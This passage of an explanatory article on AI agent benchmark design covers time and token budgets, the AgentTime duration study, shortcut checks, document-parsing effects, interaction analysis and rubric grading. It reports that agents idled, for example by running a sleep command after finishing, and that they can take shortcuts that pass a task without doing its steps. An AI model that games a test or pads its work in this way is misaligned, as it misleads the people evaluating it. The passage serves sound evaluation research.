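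McFadyen and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, measured how much a larger budget helps on different kinds of task. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same simple harness and let each run continue well past the usual budget. When the conversation grew too long, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. The gains below are averages across the models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
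|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software tests rose little because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores also rose little, even though the new budget was more than 600 times the tiny usual one. This is probably because the models all answered the medical questions without tools, so they had no way to discover their mistakes. The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

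These gains also depend on a generous scoring rule. A model could submit many answers, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In some runs the model also learned whether each answer was correct, which an assistant writing a memo would not. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. An agent with time left over can also make a finished memo worse.

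Extra time helped a great deal in AutoDataBench, where an agent has to write a new test task for another model. To be neither too easy nor too hard, the task must be one that the other model solves in one to four of six attempts. It must also be sound and call for the same kinds of judgment as an original task. With 45 minutes, the best agent, Kimi K3, scored 0.184 out of 1, and with 180 minutes it scored 0.541.

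An agent can find out how hard its draft is only by having the other model try it, and it has to repeat this test after each revision. In the 45-minute runs, agents spent most of the time reading records of the model's earlier attempts and left testing until the last few minutes, often without finishing it. To that extent the limit tested planning, and the agents prioritized badly. But on some tasks a single attempt by the other model took so long that no plan could have left time for enough attempts, so the limit tested only speed.

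The longer runs produced about three times as many usable tasks at nearly the same price, $12.62 each compared with $11.88. But they also used the model's highest reasoning setting, while the shorter runs used the default. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that the score went up, not that the extra time alone tripled it.

More reasoning can lower the score if the clock is running. Ding and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on WildClawBench at three reasoning settings with the same time limits:

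| Reasoning setting | Average time (minutes) | Tasks that ran out of time (of 60) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.1 | 4 | 50.4% |
| Medium | 6.9 | 7 | 52.6% |
| High | 9.1 | 15 | 45.0% |

At the high setting, the model spent so long thinking that it often had too little time to act. In a separate comparison, doubling the limits raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.3% to 56.5%, and halving them sharply lowered the score of every model tested. The first minutes usually add the most to the score. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents trained another model, and about 90% of its improvement on a set of school mathematics problems came in the first half of the token budget. The second half, about 11 million tokens, added 2.1 points.

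A builder can also spend a large budget on several fresh attempts and keep the best. Suppose one team makes ten independent attempts and another makes one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first team wins with probability 10/11, or odds of ten to one. In general, n attempts beat m attempts with odds of n to m. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, odds of ten to one correspond to a 400-point lead, so repeated sampling adds 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget.

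Liu and colleagues measured four agents against this on 14 open-ended problems, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Several agents initially improved by more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but all had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. At that stage, starting a new session helps more than continuing. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, so three sessions would give the better result about 82% of the time. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

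Allowing several attempts only works if something can pick out the best one. A packing puzzle comes with a score, but an agent that has written three versions of the supplier memo has no score to compare them by. If a grader picks the best version, the agent gets help it wouldn't have at work. A document test should normally allow one session and grade the single memo it produces.

### Whether agents can keep track of time

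A person in an exam can look at the clock and feel time passing. A language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from what it reads. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested how well agents manage this on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, coding, web research and editing slides. They measured three skills:

- **Duration-following:** working for as long as the user asks.
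- **Forecasting:** predicting how long a task will take.
- **Retrospection:** estimating afterward how long it took.

For the first skill, each agent did every task three times, starting fresh each time. The agents were told to work for a full period, such as 1.25, 5 or 20 minutes, and the longest requested time was usually 16 times the shortest. They ran at their highest reasoning setting and were not cut off at the requested time. The typical deviation in the table is the average factor by which the actual time differed from the requested time. For a ten-minute request, runs of five and 20 minutes both deviate by a factor of two.

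| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical deviation from the request | 2.86× | 1.77× | 1.18× |
| Increase in working time for a request 16 times longer | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |
| Typical error in forecasts | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It followed time requests much better on open-ended work, where there is always more to improve. The harness explains little of the difference between Fable and Astra, since each model behaved much as before when the researchers ran Fable in Astra's harness, Codex, and Astra in Fable's, Claude Code.

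Astra was punctual, but it may not have used the time well. In 158 of its runs with readable logs, including some that ended early or late, it spent the end of 74 rechecking earlier work. In 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. Similarly, on a science question with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock.

Extra time also made little difference to the scores. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same for the longest request as for the shortest, and it rose on only about a quarter. But on one computer task, Fable scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for 60.

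Astra was best at following a requested time but not at predicting how long it would need. All three agents tended to overestimate. Their median forecast was 15 minutes, while the median task took Fable 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own work will take.

Agents could estimate accurately how long a task had taken when they could see evidence of time, such as timestamps in their logs. Sol's typical error was 7%. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other clues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and those of Fable and Astra by about 2.6. A tool that reported the elapsed time made the estimates almost exact. The experiment used only 23 tasks, and most of the increase in Sol's and Astra's errors came from short exam questions.

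AgentTime asks the agent to work *for* 20 minutes, while an exam asks it to finish *within* 20. An agent that hands in a good memo after six minutes fails AgentTime's request but meets the exam's, so early finishes aren't a problem for a document test. The overruns, however, show that a builder can't rely on the agent to stop, so the harness has to enforce the limit. In one run, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question and thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock.

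### One limit or a curve of scores

A single time limit gives every agent the same conditions, makes the test cheaper, and produces one number that a reader can understand. Real work also has deadlines. If a manager needs the supplier memo by noon, a better memo in the evening is too late.

McFadyen and colleagues argue for reporting scores across a range of budgets. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. Comparisons between models also depend on the limit. In their results, newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so a small fixed budget hides part of their improvement over older models. The problem was worse in the AtCoder contest, where the order of the contestants reversed.

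A curve of scores at different budgets doesn't test prioritizing if every point comes from the same long runs. McFadyen and colleagues let each run continue to the largest budget and noted when it first reached its best score, which gives the score at every smaller budget without extra runs. But an agent with 10 million tokens has no reason to hurry through the first million. If it had known it had only one million, it might have skipped the background reading and finished the task. To find out how well an agent adapts to a tight budget, the builder has to run it again with that budget.

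Separate runs cost more. AgentTime's 666 duration-following runs cost about $3,000 for Sol, $9,000 for Fable and $12,000 for Astra at list prices, with only three durations and one run each. Two or three time limits are therefore a sensible compromise for most document tests. Unlike a single limit, they can show whether the score is still rising as the limit increases and whether two agents swap ranks.

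Even the largest budget won't help an agent that stops checking long before it reaches the limit, as GPT-5.4 did in DRNoise.

### A procedure for setting the limit

1. **Pilot without a limit.** Run several agents a few times on a sample of packets, with only a distant cutoff to stop runs that get stuck. Log the clock time, tokens, turns and cost of each run, and when the memo last changed in a way that mattered. Suppose that in the supplier task, good memos typically take 150,000 tokens and rarely more than 400,000.

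2. **Choose two or three budgets.** The largest should be big enough that doubling it no longer changes the score, perhaps 600,000 tokens here. The smallest should force choices, perhaps 100,000. Then check that good choices are enough, by telling an agent which documents matter and seeing whether it can finish. If it can't, the smallest budget only tests speed. Give every agent the same budgets, and use them in both the clean and noisy conditions, so that a later analysis can separate the effect of time from the effect of conflict.

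3. **Tell the agent the limit.** An agent that doesn't know its budget can't plan for it, and a sudden cutoff then measures luck as much as judgment. The instruction should say "at most" rather than "for", make clear that finishing early is fine, and explain what will happen to unfinished work. AutoDataBench tells its agents both the limit and how to check the time left.

4. **Show it a clock.** A tool that reports the remaining budget is the minimum. Since an agent may think for ten minutes before using it, the harness should also add the remaining budget to the result of every tool call. With a token limit, the clock has to count tokens in the same way as the harness.

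5. **Keep the machines out of the score.** Give every agent the same memory and processing power, with some room for brief peaks, and publish the settings. Rerun any attempt that an infrastructure fault ended, and spread the runs over several days if clock time is the main limit.

6. **Record unfinished work separately.** For each run, note whether the agent finished, ran out with a usable draft, or ran out with nothing. Ding and colleagues grade whatever an agent has produced when its time is up, which is fair, but one overall score then mixes slow work with bad work. At GPT-5.4's high reasoning setting, 15 of 60 tasks ran out of time and the score was 45.0%. If those 15 had all scored zero, the 45 finished tasks would have averaged 60%. The same calculation for the low setting, with four tasks out of time, gives 54%. The true averages are probably lower, because unfinished work can earn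 partial credit, and the finished tasks may have been the easier ones. But the longer reasoning could well have produced better memos whenever there was time to write them, and a builder who saw only the 45.0% would conclude the opposite.

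## Checking that the task needs several abilities together

In the supplier task, an agent must connect four files, reject two misleading ones and finish within a token limit. This seems to require several abilities at once, but a shortcut could let an agent skip some of them. For example, if one of the filler emails about damaged packaging mentions that 22 of the 25 trucks came on time, an agent can copy the figure without opening the gate log, and its memo may look just like one from an agent that did all the work. The best way to find such shortcuts is to remove parts of the task and see whether the score falls.

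### What multi-hop questions taught

Researchers found that some *multi-hop* questions, which should require facts from at least two texts, can be answered from just one. HotpotQA, a large collection of multi-hop questions from 2018, gives a model ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two that it needs and eight distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. The model is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call bonobos pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the model can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

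In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it couldn't connect information across paragraphs. It scored 67 on F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, while the best models at the time scored about 70. Graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs, and another group still scored 82 with one of the two needed paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues also examined 100 questions of the bonobo type by hand and judged that only 27 required both steps. In 35 the distractors were too weak, and in 26 part of the question was enough to identify the answer.

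Better distractors helped only to a limited extent. When the researchers chose paragraphs that fooled their model, its F1 fell to 47, but training the model on similar paragraphs raised it to 60.

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent shortcuts while writing the questions. They joined simple questions into chains, such as "Who was the first President of Namibia?" followed by "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" To test a link, they hid Nujoma's name in the second question and gave the question to a trained model with a set of paragraphs. They discarded the pair if the model could still name his successor, and only 26.5% of the follow-up questions passed.

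They also explained when a shortcut is more likely to succeed than doing every step. Suppose a model gets each of k steps right with probability p, independently, and can guess the final answer with probability r without doing the earlier steps. Doing every step succeeds with probability p^k, so the shortcut is better whenever r is greater than p^k. With p = 0.8 and four steps, p^k is 0.41. A coin toss on whether the supplier's contract renews would be right half the time, which is another reason to require the delivery count as well as the decision.

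To measure the remaining shortcuts, Trivedi and colleagues trained models that saw only part of each task:

| What the model saw | F1 on HotpotQA | F1 on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| The question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| The paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| The question without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 4.6 |

A score of 32 from one paragraph is still high, since the best model with everything available scored about 50 and people scored 78. So the team added a second version of each question, with the same wording but with a necessary fact missing from the paragraphs. A model got credit only if it answered the original and recognized that it couldn't answer the second version. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on the test questions.

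On HotpotQA, a model that never saw the question could often pick out the paragraphs needed to answer it, with an F1 of 67.6, so something about those paragraphs set them apart from the distractors. MuSiQue would have had the same weakness (66.4) if its distractors had come from all of Wikipedia. The score fell to zero when the distractors were paragraphs that answered other questions in the collection. A planted falsehood in a document packet can also stand out by its style if a model wrote it and people wrote everything else.

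### What later benchmarks check

Agents leave a log, so newer work also looks at how they reached an answer. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, wrote search questions for training agents and listed four risks:

- one page confirms several clues at once
- one clue is specific enough to identify the answer
- a name or number in the question lets the agent skip a step
- the agent already knows the answer

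They then recorded how many searches a successful run took, when the right answer first appeared, and whether the agent named it before it appeared in any retrieved page. An older dataset, OpenSeeker, shows why a high number of searches isn't enough to establish that a task is demanding. Successful runs took about 50 searches on average, but the answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds, and in 20% of the runs the agent named it before finding it. A builder can use early appearances to choose which logs to read, but they don't prove that the agent took a shortcut, because it may have needed the other searches to rule out other candidates.

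Deng and colleagues had a strong search agent attempt each draft question and revised the ones it solved too easily. A revision might replace "1863" with "the second half of the nineteenth century". For research reports with no single right answer, *DeepResearchEval* (2026) uses a looser check. A model writes the best report it can from memory, and another model judges whether searching would improve the report.

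### Six shortcuts in the supplier task

A whole-task test can miss the combined ability in at least six ways.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent remembers the answer from training | It gives the right figure before opening any file | Run without documents |
| The agent can guess the answer | Decisions are often right but the reasons are wrong | Run without documents and compare with chance |
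| One document is enough | The score hardly falls when the agent has only that document | Run with one document at a time |
| The false source has a recognizable style | The agent dismisses it before reading anything that refutes it | Remove the conflict, then try a true document in the same style |
| The limit never binds | The agent uses the same number of tokens with and without it | Run without a limit |
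| One weak component decides the score | Most wrong answers contain the same kind of slip | Improve that component |

One check is to run the agent without the documents. Because the supplier is invented, the agent is more likely to guess the right answer than to remember it. If renewal is the right decision in half the packets, an agent with no files should get the decision right about half the time and the count almost never. If it does much better, the assignment or the file names probably contain a clue.

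**One document at a time.** The builder runs the task once with each of the ten files alone. No single file should be enough to complete the task, and these runs would expose the stray email. Two files might still be enough together, so the builder should also remove each of the four necessary files in turn. Without the register, for example, the agent should write in its memo that a signed amendment may exist. If it still gives a firm answer, either it didn't need the register or it didn't notice that it did. Removing one file at a time works only if each fact has one source. DRNoise has two sets of true records, so a builder would have to remove both.

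Removing the dashboard and the draft amendment creates a version of the task without conflicting sources, as in DRNoise's paired design. Suppose agents score 88% with the two documents and 89% without them. They may be good at resolving conflicts, may never have opened the documents, or may have recognized them as traps by their appearance. The builder can check the log to see which files the agents opened. To test whether appearance gave the traps away, the builder can make another packet in which an identical-looking dashboard uses the gate times and is correct. An agent that also rejects this dashboard was reacting to the format or distrusts all dashboards.

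Another useful check is to give a model the ten files without the assignment and ask which two are misleading. A random guess has a 1 in 45 chance of finding both. Some success is acceptable if the model relies on good evidence, such as a missing signature on an amendment, rather than on an odd font or an unusually tidy sentence.

Running the task with and without the limit shows whether the limit matters, but the comparison has to cover which files the agent reads and how many tokens it uses, as well as its score. An agent that skips the insurance certificate and price list under a tight limit, and still writes a good memo, has shown the ability the limit was meant to test, even if its score is the same in both runs. If it reads the same files and uses the same number of tokens in both runs, the limit isn't affecting how it works.

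One check is to make part of the task easier. Suppose the gate log is a scan and many memos report 23 of 25 deliveries on time, a sign that the agents misread one arrival time. The builder can replace the scan with a typed table and run the task again. If most of the wrong counts disappear, the test was largely measuring how well agents read scans.

### OfficeQA Pro: when the parser decides

Reading scans mattered a great deal in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks. Its 133 questions draw on 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, which go back to 1939. The older issues are scans, with nested tables and many footnotes. One question requires fitting a straight line to income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942.

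Databricks first removed questions that models could answer from memory. Models could reproduce a surprising number of old statistics, including a bond-market rate for December 1995 to the nearest hundredth. On the remaining questions, three newer models scored under 3% without documents, and the best of them reached only 11.3% with web search, so answering these questions requires the document collection. The filter will become less effective over time, however, because the newer models can already answer some questions from memory that the models used for filtering could not.

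Databricks then varied whether agents got the whole collection or only the pages they needed, and whether they got the original PDFs or text that the company's parsing software had extracted from them.

| Agent | Whole collection, PDFs | Whole collection, parsed | Needed pages, PDFs | Needed pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
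| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

Databricks reports that better parsing alone gave an average relative gain of 16.1%, which matches the runs in which agents already had the right pages. When agents had to search the whole collection, the relative gains were 12.5%, 56.3% and 62.4%, or about 44% on average. Parsing also changed the ranking. Claude led GPT-5.4 by 12 points on the PDFs but trailed it by 2 on the parsed text. Much of Claude's lead on the PDFs came from how the two agents extracted text, so the PDF scores alone could have led readers to think it was much better at research.

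Three models running in Databricks' agent averaged 50.4% with the company's parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with a commercial rival. Databricks sells its parser, so it has an interest in this result, but its point about parsers in general doesn't depend on whose is best.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools, points out that swapping a component measures the total effect of the change but doesn't identify the mechanism. In the whole-collection runs, parsed text also made the agents about four to nine times faster, so some of the gain may come from having more time and working memory left for the analysis, as well as from having more accurate numbers. To separate the two, a builder can fix the token budget and log how much of it the agents use to read files.

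The best agent got a third of the questions wrong even when it was given the right pages in clean text. Most of the remaining errors came from mistakes like rounding too early or choosing the wrong statistical formula, which matter in finance but have little to do with combining documents. People found the questions hard too. On 30 questions from a larger set that included easier ones, three annotators averaged 34.6% with the full collection, compared with 50.0% for the agents. When given the needed pages, the annotators still averaged only 51.1%.

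Sometimes an agent fails because it relies on a component it should not have used. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents access to specialist scientific models, including one for astronomy. On 152 astronomy questions, the specialist scored 67%, while the agents' underlying language model scored 97% by itself. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and scored 69% on average. That score alone suggests that the agents were weak at astronomy. Only the run without tools shows that their mistake was using the specialist when the language model's own answers were better.

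### MADQA: the same score from different abilities

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduced MADQA, a set of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents. Unusually, the paper publishes its validity checks alongside its scores.

Six models given only the questions answered between 9.1% and 15.2% of them correctly, with an average of 11.2%. About 3 points came from lucky guesses on yes-or-no and other two-way questions, and the other 8 from facts the models remembered. According to the paper, when an agent scores above 80% with the documents, about 70 points reflect real comprehension.

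Another check was whether a simple word search could solve any of the questions. Searching for single words from the question typically returned about 4,000 pages, nearly all irrelevant. Two-word phrases returned about 24 pages, of which 2.6% were useful. Three-word phrases returned about one page and found 51% of the evidence. According to the paper, this proves that agents need to understand what they are looking for. That seems right for single words, but finding half the evidence with an exact phrase is a decent result for such a crude method.

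Neither check shows that agents have to combine anything. Only 17.3% of the questions need more than one page, so the overall score mostly measures whether an agent can find and read a single page. Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.2% overall, but 66.8% when the evidence was on several pages of one document and 73.0% when it was in several documents. A builder who wants to measure how well agents combine evidence should report scores on those questions separately.

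People using the same search tool also scored 82.2%, but they and Gemini often failed on different questions. On the test set, Gemini alone failed 54 questions and people alone failed 53. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar scores. People mostly failed by misreading the right page, while Gemini failed equally often by misreading and by not finding the right document.

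People and Gemini also searched differently. People got about half the questions right after a single query, while Gemini got about 12% and caught up by trying many more queries. Under a limit of three steps or fewer, Gemini did worse than both the people and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it beat Claude at the full limit of ten. Careful planning and persistence can therefore lead to the same final score, and a tight limit helps to tell them apart.

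### Crossing conflict with time pressure

Removal checks can show that a task needs each part. To find out whether two difficulties are worse together than their separate effects suggest, the builder has to test all four combinations. Here is an invented result for the supplier task:

| | Long limit | Short limit |
|---|---|---|
| **No conflict** | 90% | 80% |
| **Conflict** | 75% | 45% |

The conflict alone costs 15 points and the short limit alone costs 10. If the losses simply add up, the agent should score 90 − 15 − 10 = 65% with both. The observed score is 45%, so the interaction effect is 20 points:

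45 − 75 − 80 + 90 = −20.

Multiplying makes more sense if the conflict and the short limit each cause failures separately. The agent still writes 75/90 of its good memos with the conflict alone, and 80/90 with the short limit alone. With both, about 67% of its memos should be good (90% × 75/90 × 80/90). The agent's actual result is 22 points lower.

Both predictions are reasonable, and researchers in other fields have argued about which to use. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) reports that epidemiologists agree on adding when they ask whether two exposures act together to cause a disease. Many common statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes instead multiply odds. In this example, the odds of a good memo are 9 to 1 with neither difficulty, 3 to 1 with only the conflict and 4 to 1 with only the short limit. The conflict divides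 the odds by 3 and the limit divides them by 2.25, so multiplying predicts odds of 1.33 to 1, or a 57% chance of a good memo, when both are present.

| Assumption | Predicted score | Difference if the agent scores 45% | Difference if it scores 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses add | 65% | −20 points | −5 points |
| Ratios multiply | 67% | −22 points | −7 points |
| Odds multiply | 57% | −12 points | +3 points |

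All three methods indicate that the difficulties make each other worse at 45%, but at 60% they give different results even for the direction of the effect. The builder should therefore choose the method before seeing the results and publish all four scores, so that readers can apply another method.

OfficeQA Pro's four conditions are a real example, in which the two difficulties are messy PDFs and having to search. For Claude Opus 4.6, the losses add up exactly. It scored 66.9% with neither difficulty and lost 6.0 points with PDFs alone and 12.8 with the whole collection alone. Subtracting both losses gives 48.1%, which is what it scored with both difficulties together. GPT-5.4 scored about 10 points lower than this calculation gives, and Gemini about 4 points lower. GPT-5.4's agent ran text recognition page by page, which could make PDFs lower its score more when there are thousands of pages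 to search. But with only 133 questions, a gap of 10 points might also be chance.

Random variation is a serious problem for this design because the interaction combines the errors of four scores. Wiedmann and colleagues tested every combination of five settings, including time limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, and ran each combination five times on each task. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same combination.

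### How the scale can create or hide an interaction

*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction *removable* if changing the measurement scale can make the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated data points. A clear interaction in the original numbers disappears when the analyst takes their logarithms.

Even the interaction produced by the invented 45% disappears on any scale where going from 80% to 90% counts as much as going from 45% to 75%. Few people would choose such a scale, and *Interpretation of interaction* warns against adopting one that is hard to understand just to remove an interaction. Still, nobody knows how much extra ability it takes to go from 80% to 90%. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* raises the same problem for memory tests, where the share of items a person recalls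 probably doesn't rise linearly with memory strength.

No change of scale can remove an interaction in which an effect changes direction. For example, a short time limit might lower scores on clean packets but raise them on conflicting ones, because agents ran out of time before they reached the dashboard. Wiedmann and colleagues found such a reversal, in which more time raised the average score of the largest model but lowered that of the two smaller ones. These averages left out unfinished runs, so extra time could have lowered them by letting weak attempts finish. However, the pattern largely held among the combinations that finished under every limit.

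Scores near 0% or 100% cause a different problem, because they can't go much lower or higher. In the memory experiment in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, 9 of the 20 people with the least practice scored zero after a week. If they were forgetting faster than the others, the test could no longer detect it. The same limit can also create an interaction. Suppose a weak agent scores 20% on the easy version, 8% with the conflict and 10% with the short time limit. Subtracting both losses from 20% predicts a score of −2% when the two difficulties are combined. The lowest possible score is 0%, so an agent that fails every time still scores 2 points above the prediction.

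When an agent scores near 100%, its spare ability can hide the effect of each difficulty until both are present. A strong agent might score 99% with neither difficulty, 98% with either one and 80% with both. That is an interaction of 17 points, but perhaps each difficulty used up part of the agent's spare ability and the second one exhausted it. Packets on which agents score between about 20% and 90% in all four conditions are the most informative.

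### Why an interaction doesn't prove an ability to integrate

The token limit alone can produce the drop to 45%, even if the agent has no particular trouble combining skills. Suppose a memo without a conflict takes 80,000 tokens, resolving the conflict takes another 40,000, and the short limit is 100,000. The agent can finish when it faces only the conflict or only the short limit. When it faces both, it needs 120,000 tokens and will fail however well it resolves conflicts.

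The builder can test this explanation by giving the agent 140,000 tokens on the conflicting packets, which leaves 20,000 to spare, as on the clean ones. If the score recovers to about 65%, the agent was short of tokens. The builder can also replace the misleading documents with harmless ones that take just as long to process. If the score still drops to 45%, the conflict didn't cause the drop.

If the interaction remains after both tests, the agent may be choosing badly what to check when it is in a hurry. Choosing what to check is a fairly ordinary skill, and a separate test could measure it by asking the agent to rank the files by how urgently it needs to read them. The case for a distinct ability to integrate would be stronger if some agents showed large interactions across many packets and several pairs of difficulties, others showed small ones, and no set of separate scores could predict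 which agents would show large ones.

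## Grading the work and deciding how many tasks to use

A test can reveal such differences between agents only if good memos score higher than bad ones and an agent would score about the same on another set of packets. The builder therefore needs a reliable way to grade each memo and enough tasks to average out luck.

### A rubric for the supplier memo

In the supplier task, 22 of 25 deliveries (88%) arrived on time, so the contract doesn't renew automatically. A rubric for the memo could have six checks:

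| Check | The memo passes if it |
|---|---|
| Figure | gives both 22 of 25 and 88% |
| Source chosen | takes arrival times from the gate log and due times from the purchase orders |
| Conflict reported | mentions the dashboard's 24 of 25 and the draft amendment |
| Rule applied | rejects the dashboard because of the contract's definition of "on time", and the amendment because the register lists no signed copy |
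| Recommendation | tells the manager that the contract doesn't renew automatically |
| Uncertainty stated | points out that one more on-time delivery would have meant renewal, without hedging on the answer itself |

The last check works because 90% of 25 is 22.5, so the supplier needed 23 on-time deliveries. But the original assignment doesn't include a request to report how close the result was, so the builder has to add one. Otherwise the rubric would have the same defect as the SWE-bench Pro tasks whose hidden tests required things that weren't in the instructions.

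Each check should be narrow enough for two graders to agree on. They could easily disagree about whether a memo "handles the conflict well", but not about whether it mentions the dashboard's figure.

One mistake can make an agent fail several checks, which is also why sub-scores from a single packet are hard to trust. An agent that misreads one arrival time will report 23 of 25 and conclude that the contract renews, so it gets both the figure and the recommendation wrong. The builder could accept any recommendation that follows from the memo's own figure. This would grade the agent's reasoning more fairly, but it would give credit for bad advice. If the test is meant to show whether a manager could rely on the memo, the recommendation has to be correct to pass.

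### Partial credit and the all-pass rate

Suppose two memos each pass five of the six checks. One leaves out how close the result was, but the manager can still use it. The other has the right figure but gets the 90% threshold wrong and says that the contract renews. With partial credit, both score 83%. Both count as failures under the *all-pass rate*, which is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every check.

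The gap between the two measures grows as rubrics get longer. An agent that passes each of 20 independent checks 90% of the time has an average score of 90%, but it passes all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ = 0.122). Raising its success on each check to 95% roughly triples the all-pass rate, to 36%. If the checks were not independent and the 90% agent's failures all fell on the same tasks, its all-pass rate could be as high as 90%.

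An all-pass rate also depends on how much the rubric requires, but not on how many checks the builder splits those requirements into. Splitting "conflict reported" into one check for the dashboard and another for the amendment leaves the rate unchanged, because a memo still has to mention both. Adding a requirement can lower the rate but never raise it, so all-pass rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

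Legal work has some of the longest rubrics. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, built its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from closed sets of client documents, with rubrics modeled on how partners and clients scrutinize work. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent has to find the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 checks covering nine legal issues that the task's writers planted in the documents.

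Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks from this collection. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, worked with Harvey to add a rule about hallucinations, meaning claims that the task's documents don't support. If a deliverable contains a *material* hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, it gets no credit even if it passes every check. Minor errors don't affect the score. They added the rule because hallucinations strongly influenced which work lawyers preferred in Harvey's studies. The rule also covers unsupported claims that ordinary rubrics can easily miss because they list what a memo should contain. For example, a supplier memo could pass all six checks and still warn the manager about a cancellation fee that doesn't exist.

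The leaderboard shows how much the choice of measure matters. The words in parentheses are reasoning settings.

| Agent | Checks passed | Material hallucinations per task | All-pass rate with the hallucination rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
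| GPT-6.2 Astra (Medium) | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% |

Muse Spark 1.3 passed more of the checks than any of the other 14 leading entries but came tenth, probably because material hallucinations voided much of its work. GPT-6.2 Astra at its medium setting had almost the same final score, but it rarely hallucinated and failed more checks. A buyer would want to know which of these problems an agent has, but can't tell from the final score alone.

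Failures also seem to cluster. On a rubric of 57 checks, an agent that passed each check 94.4% of the time would pass all of them on about 4% of tasks if its failures were independent. Astra for Law passed every check on 20.8% of tasks. Some of the other rubrics may be shorter, which would also raise this figure, but clustering is likely when each legal issue has about six checks, since an agent that misses an issue will fail most of the checks for that issue.

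Artificial Analysis also reports how often agents miss no more than one or two checks, which separates a nearly perfect memo from a poor one. For the supplier task, a simpler compromise is to mark the checks on the figure and the recommendation as essential. The builder can then report the share of memos that pass both, alongside the average score and the all-pass rate.

### Four ways to grade

A rubric is one of several ways to grade the work. *Agent-Diff* (2026) sorts agent benchmarks by whether they compare the agent's steps with a reference, check the final state of the records, or use a judge's score. A judge can also compare two pieces of work directly.

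| Method | What it does well | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric checks | Shows which requirements the work meets | Misses faults that nobody listed |
| Pairwise comparison | Captures clarity and depth, which are hard to list | Can reward the better-written of two wrong memos |
| Inspecting the final state | Shows what the agent actually changed | Can't assess an explanation, or tell a lucky guess from sound work |
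| Reading the agent's steps | Helps to explain a failure | Can penalize a valid but unexpected method |

Pairwise comparison produces a ranking, so it can't show whether even the best agent is good enough. It works better as a supplement. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, for example, uses it to grade analysis and presentation, and uses pass-or-fail checks for everything else.

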